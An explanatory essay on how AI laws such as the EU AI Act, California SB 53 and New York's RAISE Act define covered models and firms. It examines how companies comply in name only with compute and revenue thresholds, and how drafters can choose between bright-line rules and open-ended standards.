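# Definitions in AI regulation: how to write them so that firms cannot comply in name only

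## What a definition does in an AI law

AI laws place duties on companies that develop or use artificial intelligence, and nearly every duty depends on a defined term. The European Union's AI Act, the broadest of these laws, puts its heaviest product requirements on "high-risk AI systems" and separate duties on the makers of "general-purpose AI models", such as the large language models behind chatbots. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover "frontier models", the ones that took the most computing power to train. The duties apply only if a company's product meets the definition, so a product that falls just short is exempt even when it is equally dangerous. A company can therefore comply with the wording of a law without reducing the danger, and drafters need to write definitions that make this hard.

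### From definition to penalty

California's SB 53 builds each of its main definitions on the one before. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. A "foundation model" is a model with broad training data, general output and many possible uses. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

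Suppose an imaginary company, Alder, had revenue of $600 million last year and has a new model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train. Both definitions apply. Alder must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that states how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. By the day it releases the model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. If Alder never publishes the framework, only the state's Attorney General can sue, for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

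If Alder's revenue were $450 million, it would still be a frontier developer, but it would no longer have to produce the framework or the quarterly summaries, and its transparency report would need only basics such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Alder would still have to report incidents, but it would not face the civil penalty for missing a report, because that penalty applies only to large frontier developers. If the model had taken 0.9 × 10^26 operations, Alder would have none of these duties, regardless of its revenue or the model's capabilities.

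Lawyers who advise such companies also start by checking whether the law covers them. The law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) puts an "applicability assessment" first in its list of steps for clients.

### What the FLOP count measures

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its numerical parameters to improve its outputs, and each adjustment takes a lot of arithmetic. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of that arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these steps. It is an amount of work, like kilometres driven, while a chip's speed is the number of operations it performs per second. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26 operations. Ten thousand such chips running continuously would need about 116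 days.

The training compute figure does not directly measure what a model can do. Legislators use it because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and because a developer can estimate it before training starts.

### Proxies and their two errors

That makes training compute a proxy: a measurable quantity that a law uses in place of the thing it cares about.

Suppose a town wants to keep overweight vehicles off a weak old bridge. Weighing every vehicle takes a scale and an attendant, but anyone at the roadside can count axles, so the town uses axles as a proxy for weight and bans vehicles with more than three. The rule bans an empty four-axle lorry, even though it would do the bridge no harm. This is over-inclusion, catching cases that the rule's purpose does not reach. The rule also allows a two-axle truck overloaded with gravel, which might crack the bridge. This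 is under-inclusion, missing cases that the purpose does reach. Lowering the limit to two axles reduces under-inclusion but increases over-inclusion. Whatever the limit, once hauliers know the rule, some will buy trucks that comply with it and overload them. Under-inclusion tends to grow after a rule takes effect, because the people it governs can see where the gap is.

Legislatures often accept such errors knowingly. In the findings of SB 53, California's lawmakers acknowledged that the act may be under-inclusive, since models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and may need further legislation. They also told the state's Department of Technology to aim for new definitions that let developers determine before training whether they are covered, are simple, and allow outsiders to verify the answer. Much of the appeal of proxies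 is that they do well on the first two aims.

A definition can also be too broad. The AI Act treats some AI inside regulated products as high-risk if it is a "safety component". The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, narrowed that term because legislators judged that the old definition risked reaching further than the danger justified. Whether a system has a safety function now depends on the purpose that its provider (the party that develops the system and puts it on the market) states for it. The law firm Orrick, in *EU AI Act Update* (2026), adds that a system still qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety. Without this second test, the provider's stated purpose alone would decide whether a system is a safety component.

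### Three versions of one company

Suppose Alder has not yet trained any models and wants a small one to sort customer emails. Training it takes 10^24 operations. Alder concludes that SB 53 does not apply, which is an honest classification because it fits both the law's wording and its purpose.

In another version, Alder wants a model as capable as its rivals' best. The engineers plan a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but management stops it at 0.98 × 10^26 to stay below the legal threshold. Alder uses the saved computing power to let the finished model reason for longer before it answers. Those operations don't count as training. Suppose this model performs as well as the one originally planned. Everything Alder tells the state is true, but the state gets no framework and no incident reports for a model of the kind it was worried about. This is strategic compliance, meaning conduct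 that satisfies the wording of a law while defeating its purpose. It is also regulatory arbitrage, which is strategic compliance by restructuring a product, a firm or a transaction so that it falls into a less regulated category.

Strategic compliance is the broader of the two ideas. A company that clearly meets the definition could, without restructuring anything, publish a frontier AI framework so vague that no conduct would ever breach it.

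In the last version, Alder plainly violates the law. It completes the full run, publishes nothing, and tells anyone who asks that training took 0.9 × 10^26 operations.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Inspections and penalties deter a company that lies about its training run, and better wording would add little. The company that stopped at 0.98 × 10^26 has broken no rule, so larger penalties would make no difference, and only a change in the text can bring its model under the law. Strategic compliance and honest classification can look identical from outside. If Alder had stopped at the same point because its money ran out, the count, the model and the danger would all be the same, and only a few internal emails would be different. A drafter who wants to close the gap can usually ignore the motive and ask whether a dangerous model has ended up outside the definition.

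Some choices that favour a firm are not avoidance. In New York's act, the legislature let large developers agree with the regulator on a slower schedule for their quarterly risk summaries, and DWT advises clients to consider asking for one.

### Which texts bind

The words that settle a case are often outside the statute. A statute binds everyone it covers, and only the legislature can change it, but in the EU the European Commission can also alter certain parts of the AI Act, including the list of high-risk uses and the thresholds for the most capable general-purpose models. It does this by delegated act, a binding rule adopted under a power in the statute. Under the procedure that the European Parliament and Council restated in July, either body can block a delegated act by objecting within three months, or six if one of them asks for an extension.

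New York's RAISE Act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make binding rules. California's SB 53 gives no agency such a power, as DWT notes. The California Department of Technology can recommend a new definition of "frontier model", but it takes effect only if the legislature passes it.

Guidelines are weaker because they set out how the Commission reads the act, and a court may read it differently. They still matter in practice, and EU member states must take them into account when setting rules on penalties. A code of practice is voluntary. The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 gives providers of general-purpose AI models one way to show that they comply, but they may choose another.

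Technical standards, which are specifications from standards bodies, are voluntary too, but some have a special legal effect in the EU. If a company follows a "harmonised" standard whose details appear in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities must presume that it complies with the matching requirements. The Code of Practice carries no such presumption, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. The briefing also reports that the two European bodies responsible for the standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still developing the rest. The Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

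Under SB 53, a large frontier developer that departs from its own framework faces the same penalty, up to $1 million, as one that never published a framework. A company's own document would not ordinarily have this legal force.

With all these layers, drafters risk writing a statute that looks strict but leaves its key term to be defined in a text that is not legally binding.

### The laws and their dates

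The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Law | Term on which it turns | Applies from | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose AI model | 2 August 2025; enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 | Applies |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI system: listed uses such as hiring, education and credit | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | Postponed |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI system: safety components and regulated products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | Postponed |
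| Digital Omnibus on AI (amends the AI Act) | Safety component; small mid-cap enterprise | 27 July 2026; new bans on "nudifier" systems and AI child abuse material from 2 December 2026 | In force |
| California SB 53 | Frontier model; large frontier developer | 1 January 2026; first annual state reports due 1 January 2027 | Applies |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier model; large frontier developer | 1 January 2027 | Signed and amended, not yet applicable |

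According to the law firm Cooley, the EU postponed the dates for its high-risk rules mainly because the technical standards were late. The new dates come with a definition of exempt systems, which covers any high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply, until its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Cooley reads the exemption as covering a whole type and model, so a provider that has lawfully sold one unit can keep selling identical ones. A vendor of hiring software thus has a reason to launch before December 2027 and then describe every later update as minor.

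New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Congress could still displace both state laws. A House draft from June would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*), and a Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Neither draft has become law.

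### Why a company would rather be outside

For most breaches by providers of high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The amendment of July 2026 also lets the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory unit for AI, impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company under its supervision refuses an inspection or ignores an order. The ordinary maximum depends on how the law defines company size. For a "small mid-cap", which Orrick describes as a firm with fewer than 750 staff that also stays under a limit on turnover or on its balance sheet, the maximum is the lower of €15 million and 3% of turnover. A firm with 700 staff and a turnover of €150 million therefore risks at most €4.5 million. If it grows to 750 staff with the same turnover, the maximum rises to €15 million.

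American penalties are modest by comparison. New York's are $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The amendments cut them from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. For a company with annual revenue above $500 million, a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Fines of this size alone seem unlikely to lead anyone to redesign a training run.

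Compliance costs money even for a company that never breaks a rule, and estimates of that cost conflict. The assessment body BSI (2025) charges €2,390 a day to examine a provider's quality management system under the AI Act. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), the policy analyst Ben Mueller puts the cost of setting up such a system at hundreds of thousands of euros. Commission staff replied that most companies making AI systems already had one, so including that cost would be misleading. For large models, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) put compliance at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model under the strictest draft then being considered. The Future Society used the result to argue for tougher rules. Both estimates came from participants in the debate and predate the final law, so neither shows what companies have paid.

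Some of the burden on a large frontier developer comes from legal duties rather than direct expense. The developer must publish how it assesses its own risks and report its incidents to the state, and it can be penalized for breaking commitments it wrote itself. In New York, it must also file a disclosure statement with the regulator and pay a share of the supervising office's running costs.

How hard a company will try to stay outside a category depends on how these costs compare with what it would lose by staying out. Staying under 10^26 operations may mean giving up some capability, which is what a frontier developer sells. Rewording the stated purpose of hiring software costs almost nothing and might save a small vendor from paying six figures for a quality system. Given these figures, the incentive to stay out should be stronger for the EU's high-risk category, where the definitions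 depend most on what providers write about their own products.

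## Choosing between a bright-line rule and an open-ended standard

Definitions in AI law take two basic forms. California's limit of 10^26 operations is a bright-line rule, a legal test in which a stated fact, such as a number, settles the answer in advance. The EU AI Act uses an open-ended standard, a test that somebody must apply with judgement in each case, when it exempts some hiring and credit systems if they pose no "significant risk of harm". Companies can exploit both forms, by stopping a training run just under the limit or by describing a product so that its risk sounds insignificant. Lawyers and economists argued about the choice between rules and standards long before AI laws existed, and much of their evidence comes from tax and accounting.

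### Who works out the answer, and when

Kaplow's (1992) economic analysis, *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two forms by when the content of the law is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court or agency decides what an open-ended standard requires afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule. A ban on driving too fast for the conditions is an open-ended standard, and a driver learns for certain what it required only when a judge rules on the case.

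Rules usually cost more to create because lawmakers have to do the research in advance, but they only do it once. Open-ended standards cost less to create but more to use, because every company needs advice on its own position and every court has to repeat the analysis. Kaplow added that people are more likely to comply when they can find out cheaply, before acting, how the law applies to them.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a bright-line definition costs 10 million to research and write, plus 10,000 each time someone has to work out whether it applies. An open-ended definition costs 1 million to write and 100,000 per case. The bright-line definition costs 9 million more at the start but saves 90,000 per case, so both cost 11 million in total at 100 cases, and the bright-line definition is cheaper beyond that. A company checking its own product counts as a case, so there can be many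 cases even if few disputes reach a court.

By this reasoning, AI laws seem to use rules and standards in the wrong places. SB 53 uses a numerical threshold for frontier models, even though so few companies train them that an open-ended standard would fit better. Hiring software has many vendors, which favours a rule, but the AI Act's exemption depends on whether a system poses a "significant risk". Part of the explanation is that a legislature can skip the research and pick a round number with little effort. The resulting law then covers some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones.

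Kaplow also warned against confusing when a law's content is decided with how detailed the law is. A legislature could fix a complicated rule in advance, such as a formula that combines training compute, test scores and number of users, and a court applying an open-ended standard could look at only one factor. Critics who compare a crude compute threshold with a careful expert judgement are therefore mixing the two. Some of the threshold's errors come from its simplicity, and a more detailed rule would reduce them but take more work to draft.

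### Adding the loss from avoidance

So far the example assumes that both definitions catch dangerous products equally well. Kaplow's later encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997), discusses the schemes people use to get around simple commands. The cost comparison can include these schemes.

Suppose that in 5% of cases a company restructures its product to escape the rule, and each escape causes 1 million in expected public harm. This adds an average of 50,000 to the cost of each case under the rule and raises the break-even point from 100 cases to 225. If companies escape in 10% of cases, the rule costs 110,000 per case and is never cheaper than the standard, however many cases there are. At an escape rate of 9%, the expected harm from avoidance equals the 90,000 per case that the rule would otherwise save.

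| Number of cases | Open-ended standard | Rule, no avoidance | Rule, 5% avoidance | Rule, 10% avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 million | 10.2 million | 11.2 million | 12.2 million |
| 100 | 11 million | 11 million | 16 million | 21 million |
| 225 | 23.5 million | 12.25 million | 23.5 million | 34.75 million |
| 1,000 | 101 million | 20 million | 70 million | 120 million |

Companies get around open-ended standards too, so only the difference between the losses from avoidance under a rule and under a standard matters. If those losses are 20,000 per case under the standard, the break-even point at 5% avoidance falls from 225 cases to 150.

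These drawbacks change over time. Avoidance of a rule tends to spread, because companies can copy the first one to find a way around it. An open-ended standard becomes easier to apply as courts decide cases. Once a court has held that software for ranking job applicants poses a significant risk, the next vendor of such software can read the judgment. Precedent slowly makes the standard more like a rule, with boundaries that companies can study.

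A rule also needs replacing sooner when the technology changes quickly. Suppose 50 cases arise each year and each rewrite of the rule's number costs 10 million. If the number must be replaced every year, each rewrite covers only 50 cases, and the rule is a worse choice than the standard even if nobody avoids it. If the number lasts ten years, it covers 500 cases, and the rule is clearly better even with 5% avoidance.

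### Why courts enforce a line in the wrong place

Avoidance works only because officials apply a rule even when it gives a bad result. *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991), a work of legal philosophy, defines a rule this way. Lawmakers start from a purpose, such as keeping irresponsible people from driving, and turn it into a generalisation that is easier to apply, such as a minimum driving age of 16. That limit excludes some 15-year-olds who would drive carefully and allows some adults who drive badly. It is a rule in Schauer's sense if the police stop even a careful 15-year-old, and only a rule of thumb if they let the 15-year-old drive because the purpose is satisfied.

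A company that stops training at 0.98 × 10^26 operations, just under a threshold of 10^26, expects courts to apply the number as written, whatever the model can do. Honest companies rely on this too. If courts set the threshold aside whenever applying it would defeat the rule's purpose, companies could no longer use it to know in advance whether the rule covered them.

Schauer noticed that a rule that covers too much seems easier to correct than one that covers too little. His example is a restaurant sign that bans dogs. Narrowing the rule to let in a well-behaved guide dog seems to take less authority than widening it to keep out bears and pigs. Lawyers also often presume that a legislature that names some things means to leave out the rest. Schauer cautioned that this difference depends on how much one fears overreach by officials.

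A regulator can more easily decline to pursue a harmless AI model above a threshold than bring in a dangerous one below it. A drafter who is unsure where to set the threshold therefore has a reason to set it low and let the regulator grant exemptions. The drawbacks are that developers of harmless models face more paperwork and that the regulator could use exemptions to favour some firms.

Even a rule that matches its purpose perfectly when lawmakers write it can fail to serve that purpose in circumstances that nobody could have foreseen. The imaginary company Alder exploited such a mismatch when it moved computing power from training to longer reasoning.

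### How companies use precise wording

In the 1980s, British law required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' debts in its accounts. The Companies Act 1985 treated a company as a subsidiary if the parent owned more than half of its equity capital or controlled who sat on its board. *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) describes a simple way around both tests. The parent and its bank each took half the shares in a new company and appointed half its directors, so the parent neither owned more than half nor controlled who sat on the board. But the parent's directors had two votes each and the bank's had one, so the parent controlled every decision while keeping the new company's debts out of its own accounts. Household-name companies routinely used devices like this.

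McBarnet calls strategic compliance "creative compliance", an idea she developed with Christopher Whelan in their 1991 article *The Elusive Spirit of the Law*. Lawyers who practise it look for gaps in a text, exemptions that they can restructure a business to fit, and rigid definitions and thresholds. The more exact the wording, the easier it is for them to work out how to comply in name only.

When lawmakers add another exact rule, firms often find another way around it. British financial firms paid staff bonuses in shares because shares were free of national insurance, a payroll tax. Parliament extended the tax to any commodity traded on a recognised exchange, and firms switched to fine wine, which could also be turned into cash at once. For subsidiaries, Parliament switched to a broader test in the Companies Act 1989, based on whether the parent actually dominated the other company, whatever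 the form of its control. A similar question arises under SB 53 because its revenue test counts a developer together with its affiliates.

According to McBarnet, precise wording leads to avoidance only when companies also have money or expertise and treat the law as material they can work to their advantage. They risk little, because even if a court rejects a scheme, the company has relied on a legal argument and usually escapes the stigma of fraud. McBarnet and Whelan did not think broad principles were a complete answer either. Businesses ask for guidance on what a principle means, and detailed guidance can become the next set of rules to get around.

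### When precision reduces certainty

*Rules and Principles* (Braithwaite, 2002) argues that precise rules give more certainty than broad principles when the conduct is simple and stable and little money is at stake, but less when it is complex, changes quickly and involves large economic interests. This is a reply to the obvious objection that broad wording leaves everyone guessing. In complex fields, rules accumulate because lawmakers close each gap with another one, which has edges and exceptions of its own and may conflict with the rules around it. Each rule may be clear, but the whole set becomes hard to predict, and the companies with most to gain learn its inconsistencies first.

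Braithwaite's best evidence came from nursing homes, where Australian inspectors using 31 broadly worded outcomes agreed with one another more often than American inspectors using hundreds of detailed requirements. The American inspectors could not check every requirement, so they checked different ones.

*Constructing Compliance* (Picciotto, 2004), a paper on international tax, describes Braithwaite's proposal to combine broad principles with detailed rules that do not claim to be exhaustive. A company then gains nothing by showing that the detailed rules don't mention its arrangement. An AI law on this pattern might cover any model capable of causing catastrophic harm and give models trained with more than 10^26 operations as one example.

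Whether this would work for AI depends on how much people already agree about what the principle means. In a speech, the British judge Philip Sales (2025) explained that people look to shared social and moral standards to understand a test such as "reasonable". He argued that flexibility can make the law more predictable when the law follows those standards. Nursing-home inspectors share an idea of decent care, and most people would recognise some kinds of unfair hiring. People agree much less about catastrophic risk from AI models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, noted that experts disagree about how likely severe harms are. Braithwaite's argument therefore seems stronger for high-risk uses than for frontier models, at least until regulators and developers have dealt with one another enough to form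 a common view.

### A simulation of firms learning where the line is

McBarnet's cases show that companies exploit exact wording, but they cannot show how much more often than companies would exploit vague wording. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) makes this comparison with a computer simulation. In each run, 80 firms choose repeatedly among seven strategies, which range from doing more than the law requires to openly breaking it. The firms learn which strategies to use by trial and error and by copying profitable competitors. Each firm's conduct has a risk score, and the law sets a maximum. The simulation measures the share of firms within a narrow band just inside that limit.

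The simulation compared five regimes, with 30 runs of each that differed only in their random starting values. In one regime the rule is ambiguous, so firms and the regulator get an imprecise reading of where conduct stands. In the other four the rule is machine-readable, meaning software can check it.

| Regime | Share of firms just inside the line | Harm to consumers (model's own scale) |
|---|---|---|
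| Ambiguous rule, no updates | 0.367 | 0.175 |
| Machine-readable rule, no updates | 0.411 | 0.202 |
| Machine-readable, regulator adjusts threshold and audits | 0.409 | 0.194 |
| Machine-readable, regulator learns by trial and error | 0.382 | 0.183 |
| Machine-readable, adjusted, with randomised audits and a check on outcomes | 0.380 | 0.177 |

Making the rule machine-readable raised the share of firms near the line from 0.367 to 0.411. The share that appeared to be near the line, judged by the signal the regulator sees, rose much more, from 0.281 to 0.403. Much of that larger rise came from better measurement, so a real regulator could easily overestimate how much firms' behaviour had changed.

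Adjusting the threshold hardly affected the clustering, because firms moved to the new threshold. Compared run by run with the fixed machine-readable rule, it lowered the share near the threshold by 0.002, an effect He could not distinguish from zero. The regulator that learned by trial and error did better but changed its rules constantly.

Adding randomised audits and an outcome check produced the largest improvement, with the expected number of audits unchanged. The outcome check lets the regulator step in when a firm appears to be causing harm, even if the firm is inside the line. In a smaller set of runs, He removed each part separately. Harm rose from 0.177 to 0.197 without the outcome check, but only to 0.179 without the randomised audits. Even with both, about 80% of firms still used strategies that He classed as working the edge.

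These numbers don't estimate how real firms behave, because the simulation uses invented costs, profits and harms for every strategy. It makes operating at the edge of a rule both cheaper and more harmful than ordinary compliance, and it makes firms copy one another more readily when rules are machine-readable. Such assumptions are enough to produce clustering in the simulation, but that result cannot show that AI companies cluster, or by how much. Drafters need field evidence of what firms do at real thresholds to answer those questions.

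It is also a weak test of bright-line rules against open-ended standards. The "ambiguous" regime still has a numerical limit, though a blurred one, whereas a standard such as "significant risk" has none. It also leaves out courts, lobbying and differences in legal advice, through which vague laws do much of their harm. The low harm in the ambiguous regime is therefore not a reason to write vague laws.

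### What vagueness costs

The oldest objection to open-ended standards is that, in fairness, people should be able to find out what the law requires before the state punishes them. *Does the Use of General Anti-Avoidance Rules to Combat Tax Avoidance Breach Principles of the Rule of Law?*, a chapter on tax law, says that this principle requires legislatures to define crimes precisely, though it accepts that even the most specific rules leave borderline cases. The objection is weaker for most AI duties, which carry civil fines, but a fine of €15 million is still severe. The objection may carry particular weight in Europe. The legal scholar James Maxeiner writes that Europeans have made legal certainty a general principle of their law, while Americans are resigned to a good deal of legal uncertainty.

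A drafter can meet part of this objection by making tests more precise when their consequences are more serious. A vague test is much easier to defend if it only requires a company to answer the regulator's questions than if it exposes the company to a fine. He similarly recommends that outcome checks normally lead to a review, with notice and reasons, rather than automatic liability.

Vague words also give more discretion to the officials who apply them. Two national authorities in the EU could disagree about whether identical hiring tools pose a significant risk. An official could be stricter with a company that the government dislikes. A UK Government paper on regulatory approaches lists better control of regulators' discretion among the perceived advantages of detailed rules.

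Small firms may respond by doing more than the law requires. For a firm with 100 staff and a turnover of €40 million, the AI Act caps the fine for most breaches of the high-risk rules at the lower of €15 million and 3% of turnover, which here is €1.2 million. If the firm sees a 10% chance of paying that maximum, its expected loss is €120,000, which might exceed the cost of full compliance if it already has a quality management system. It could reasonably comply in full or drop the product, even though its system is probably exempt. *Certainty in Tax*, a paper from the accountancy body ACCA, makes the related point that small businesses may lack the resources to deal with complexity in their tax affairs.

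*On the Virtues of Simple Standards*, by Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci, offers a more hopeful theory. Under an open-ended standard, people hold different beliefs about what the law requires, and each person's belief can match what the law would ideally require of them. A company with a dangerous product worries more than one with a harmless product and so takes more care, without lawmakers having to write a separate rule for each. This would be an advantage in AI regulation if companies with more dangerous products did worry more, but how much they worry may depend instead on the quality of their legal advice.

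A large developer can pay for a favourable legal opinion, discuss the text with the regulator for months and then litigate. If it wins, its reading becomes the law for everyone. McBarnet found that companies' lawyers may also create unclear areas on purpose, rather than just waiting for them to turn up. Under an open-ended standard, a drafter therefore has to expect firms to argue about the meaning of a word instead of engineering a product around a number. Arguing is more expensive than stopping below a number only if someone is able to contest the firm's reading.

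In *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis*, Ford concluded from the 2008 crisis that regulation by broad principle is risky without an effective regulator. Ford still preferred it to a rush towards more detailed rules.

### How the AI Act mixes the two

Few laws are purely rules or purely standards. *A Prescription to Retire the Rhetoric of "Principles-Based Systems" in Corporate Law* (Cunningham, 2007) called it a widespread misconception that complex systems of regulation fit either label. The AI Act combines the two forms in two ways.

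Under the EU AI Act, the basic test for the most capable general-purpose models is whether they have "high-impact capabilities", which is an open-ended standard. The act presumes that a model meets it if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, though the provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model that meets the standard but falls below the threshold, so a provider gains less by stopping just under it than it would in California.

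For high-risk uses, the act reverses the order. It starts from a list of uses such as hiring and credit, then exempts systems that pose no significant risk. A firmer rule limits the exemption by treating any listed system that profiles people as high-risk. But the provider is the first to judge whether its own product is exempt, when the regulator may know nothing about it. The "significant risk" standard therefore protects the public much less than it would if an official applied it.

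### A decision procedure

The theory reduces to four questions, which a drafter can ask about each term separately.

1. **How often will the question arise before the text needs replacing?** Thousands of similar cases justify the research behind a good rule. A few dozen unusual ones favour judgement.

2. **How fast is the technology moving, compared with the law?** A number is safer if an agency can change it in months than if a legislature has to pass a new act. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advise lawmakers to plan for replacing the metric itself as well as the value.

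3. **How cheaply can a company change the proxy without changing the danger?** Rewording a product description is far cheaper than giving up training compute. Where the change is cheap, the proxy should only create a presumption, with an open-ended test behind it or an anti-avoidance clause, which disregards arrangements made to escape the rule.

4. **Can the regulator apply a judgement and defend it?** It needs technical staff, access to companies' information, the power to issue guidance and the money to go to court. If it lacks these, a bright line is the better choice, set low to allow for the models that would otherwise slip beneath it. California is in this position, since no agency there can make binding rules under SB 53. The small number of frontier developers and the speed of the technology both favour an open-ended standard, but only the Attorney General could enforce one, one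 lawsuit at a time.

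## Defining a frontier model by computing power and revenue

California and New York set their threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 training operations, ten times the figure at which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model belongs to the most capable class. According to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026), these figures were still in place in October 2026. On 4 December Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released during the year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that some of these models had advanced what AI could do. The rules for counting operations matter as well as the threshold, because they can more than double a model's total.

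### The thresholds compared

The lower of the EU's two thresholds helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The AI Act defines such a model by the range of tasks it can perform competently and gives no number, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply one. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. An earlier working paper had suggested 10^22 (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). The Commission raised the figure because its examples below 10^23 came from academics and non-profits that had trained models only for research.

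This lower threshold of 10^23 operations is only an indicator of whether a model is general-purpose. A model that transcribes speech may take 10^24 operations to train, but it isn't general-purpose because it only transcribes. A model below the threshold can still qualify if it is unusually versatile.

The act itself sets the upper threshold, 10^25. It presumes that a model above this threshold is a general-purpose model with systemic risk, and the model's provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

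Unlike EU law, California's SB 53 makes no exceptions for models above the computing threshold and gives regulators no power to designate models below it. New York now uses the same definition as California. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| Text | Computing power | Money test | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Above 10^23 (indicator) | None | Training of the larger model does not count |
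| EU, systemic risk | Above 10^25 (presumption) | None | Training of the larger model does not count |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, for most duties | No clause |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed and signed in 2025 | Above 10^26 | Model's computing cost above $100 million | Covered if computing cost exceeded $5 million |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, for most duties | No clause |

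### How New York lost its clause on distilled models

Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model can pick up much of the larger one's ability with far less computing power. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) therefore defined a frontier model as either a model above 10^26 operations that cost more than $100 million in computing, or any model distilled from such a model at a computing cost of more than $5 million.

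Governor Kathy Hochul signed that text only after the legislature agreed to change it. In her memorandum, which DWT quotes, she objected that the bill placed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the earlier article and adopted California's definitions. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amendment removed both the cost test and the distillation branch.

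The dropped clause also had gaps. It applied only when the larger model met the first branch of the definition, so a model distilled from a distilled model was exempt. It also required the smaller model to have "similar or equivalent capabilities", and a developer could dispute whether its model did.

Dropping the cost test, however, made the definition broader. Under the 2025 text, a training run's cost depended on average US cloud prices on the day it began, so as computing got cheaper, larger runs would fall below the dollar threshold. Suppose a chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice. A run of 10^26 operations then takes about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the run costs $140 million and the model is covered. At $1.40 an hour, the same run costs $98 million and the model is exempt.

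### The revenue test

Most of SB 53's requirements apply only to companies that cross both the computing and the revenue thresholds (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million in response to opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025). They also removed duties that would have covered foundation models below the computing threshold.

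The revenue of affiliates counts too. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control, directly or through intermediaries. A large group therefore cannot avoid the revenue threshold by moving its AI lab into a subsidiary with no sales. But neither state's act defines control. If a large technology company owns 30% of a start-up and supplies all its chips, the start-up counts only its own revenue unless a court decides that these ties amount to control. Firms could try to avoid such a finding with the vote-splitting device that British companies used in the 1980s.

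The test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a company whose revenue jumped from $200 million in 2027 to $2 billion in 2028 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2029.

SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to keep the category focused on "well-resourced" developers, which makes revenue a proxy for resources, but a poor one for AI start-ups. A lab with no product to sell has no revenue, even if it has raised $3 billion from investors and could easily pay for the $140 million training run in the example above. New York's 2025 text would have covered such a lab once it did that run, because it defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It would be harder for a lab to stay under that figure than to delay its first sales.

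### Which operations count

Under the EU's upper threshold, the general rule is to count all computing that contributed to the model's capabilities. The guidelines then give examples.

| Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly adjusts the model's parameters | Testing the model, including attempts to make it misbehave |
| Generating private synthetic data for training | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
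| Training any earlier model whose parameters go into the new one | Training the larger model used in distillation |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score outputs |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |

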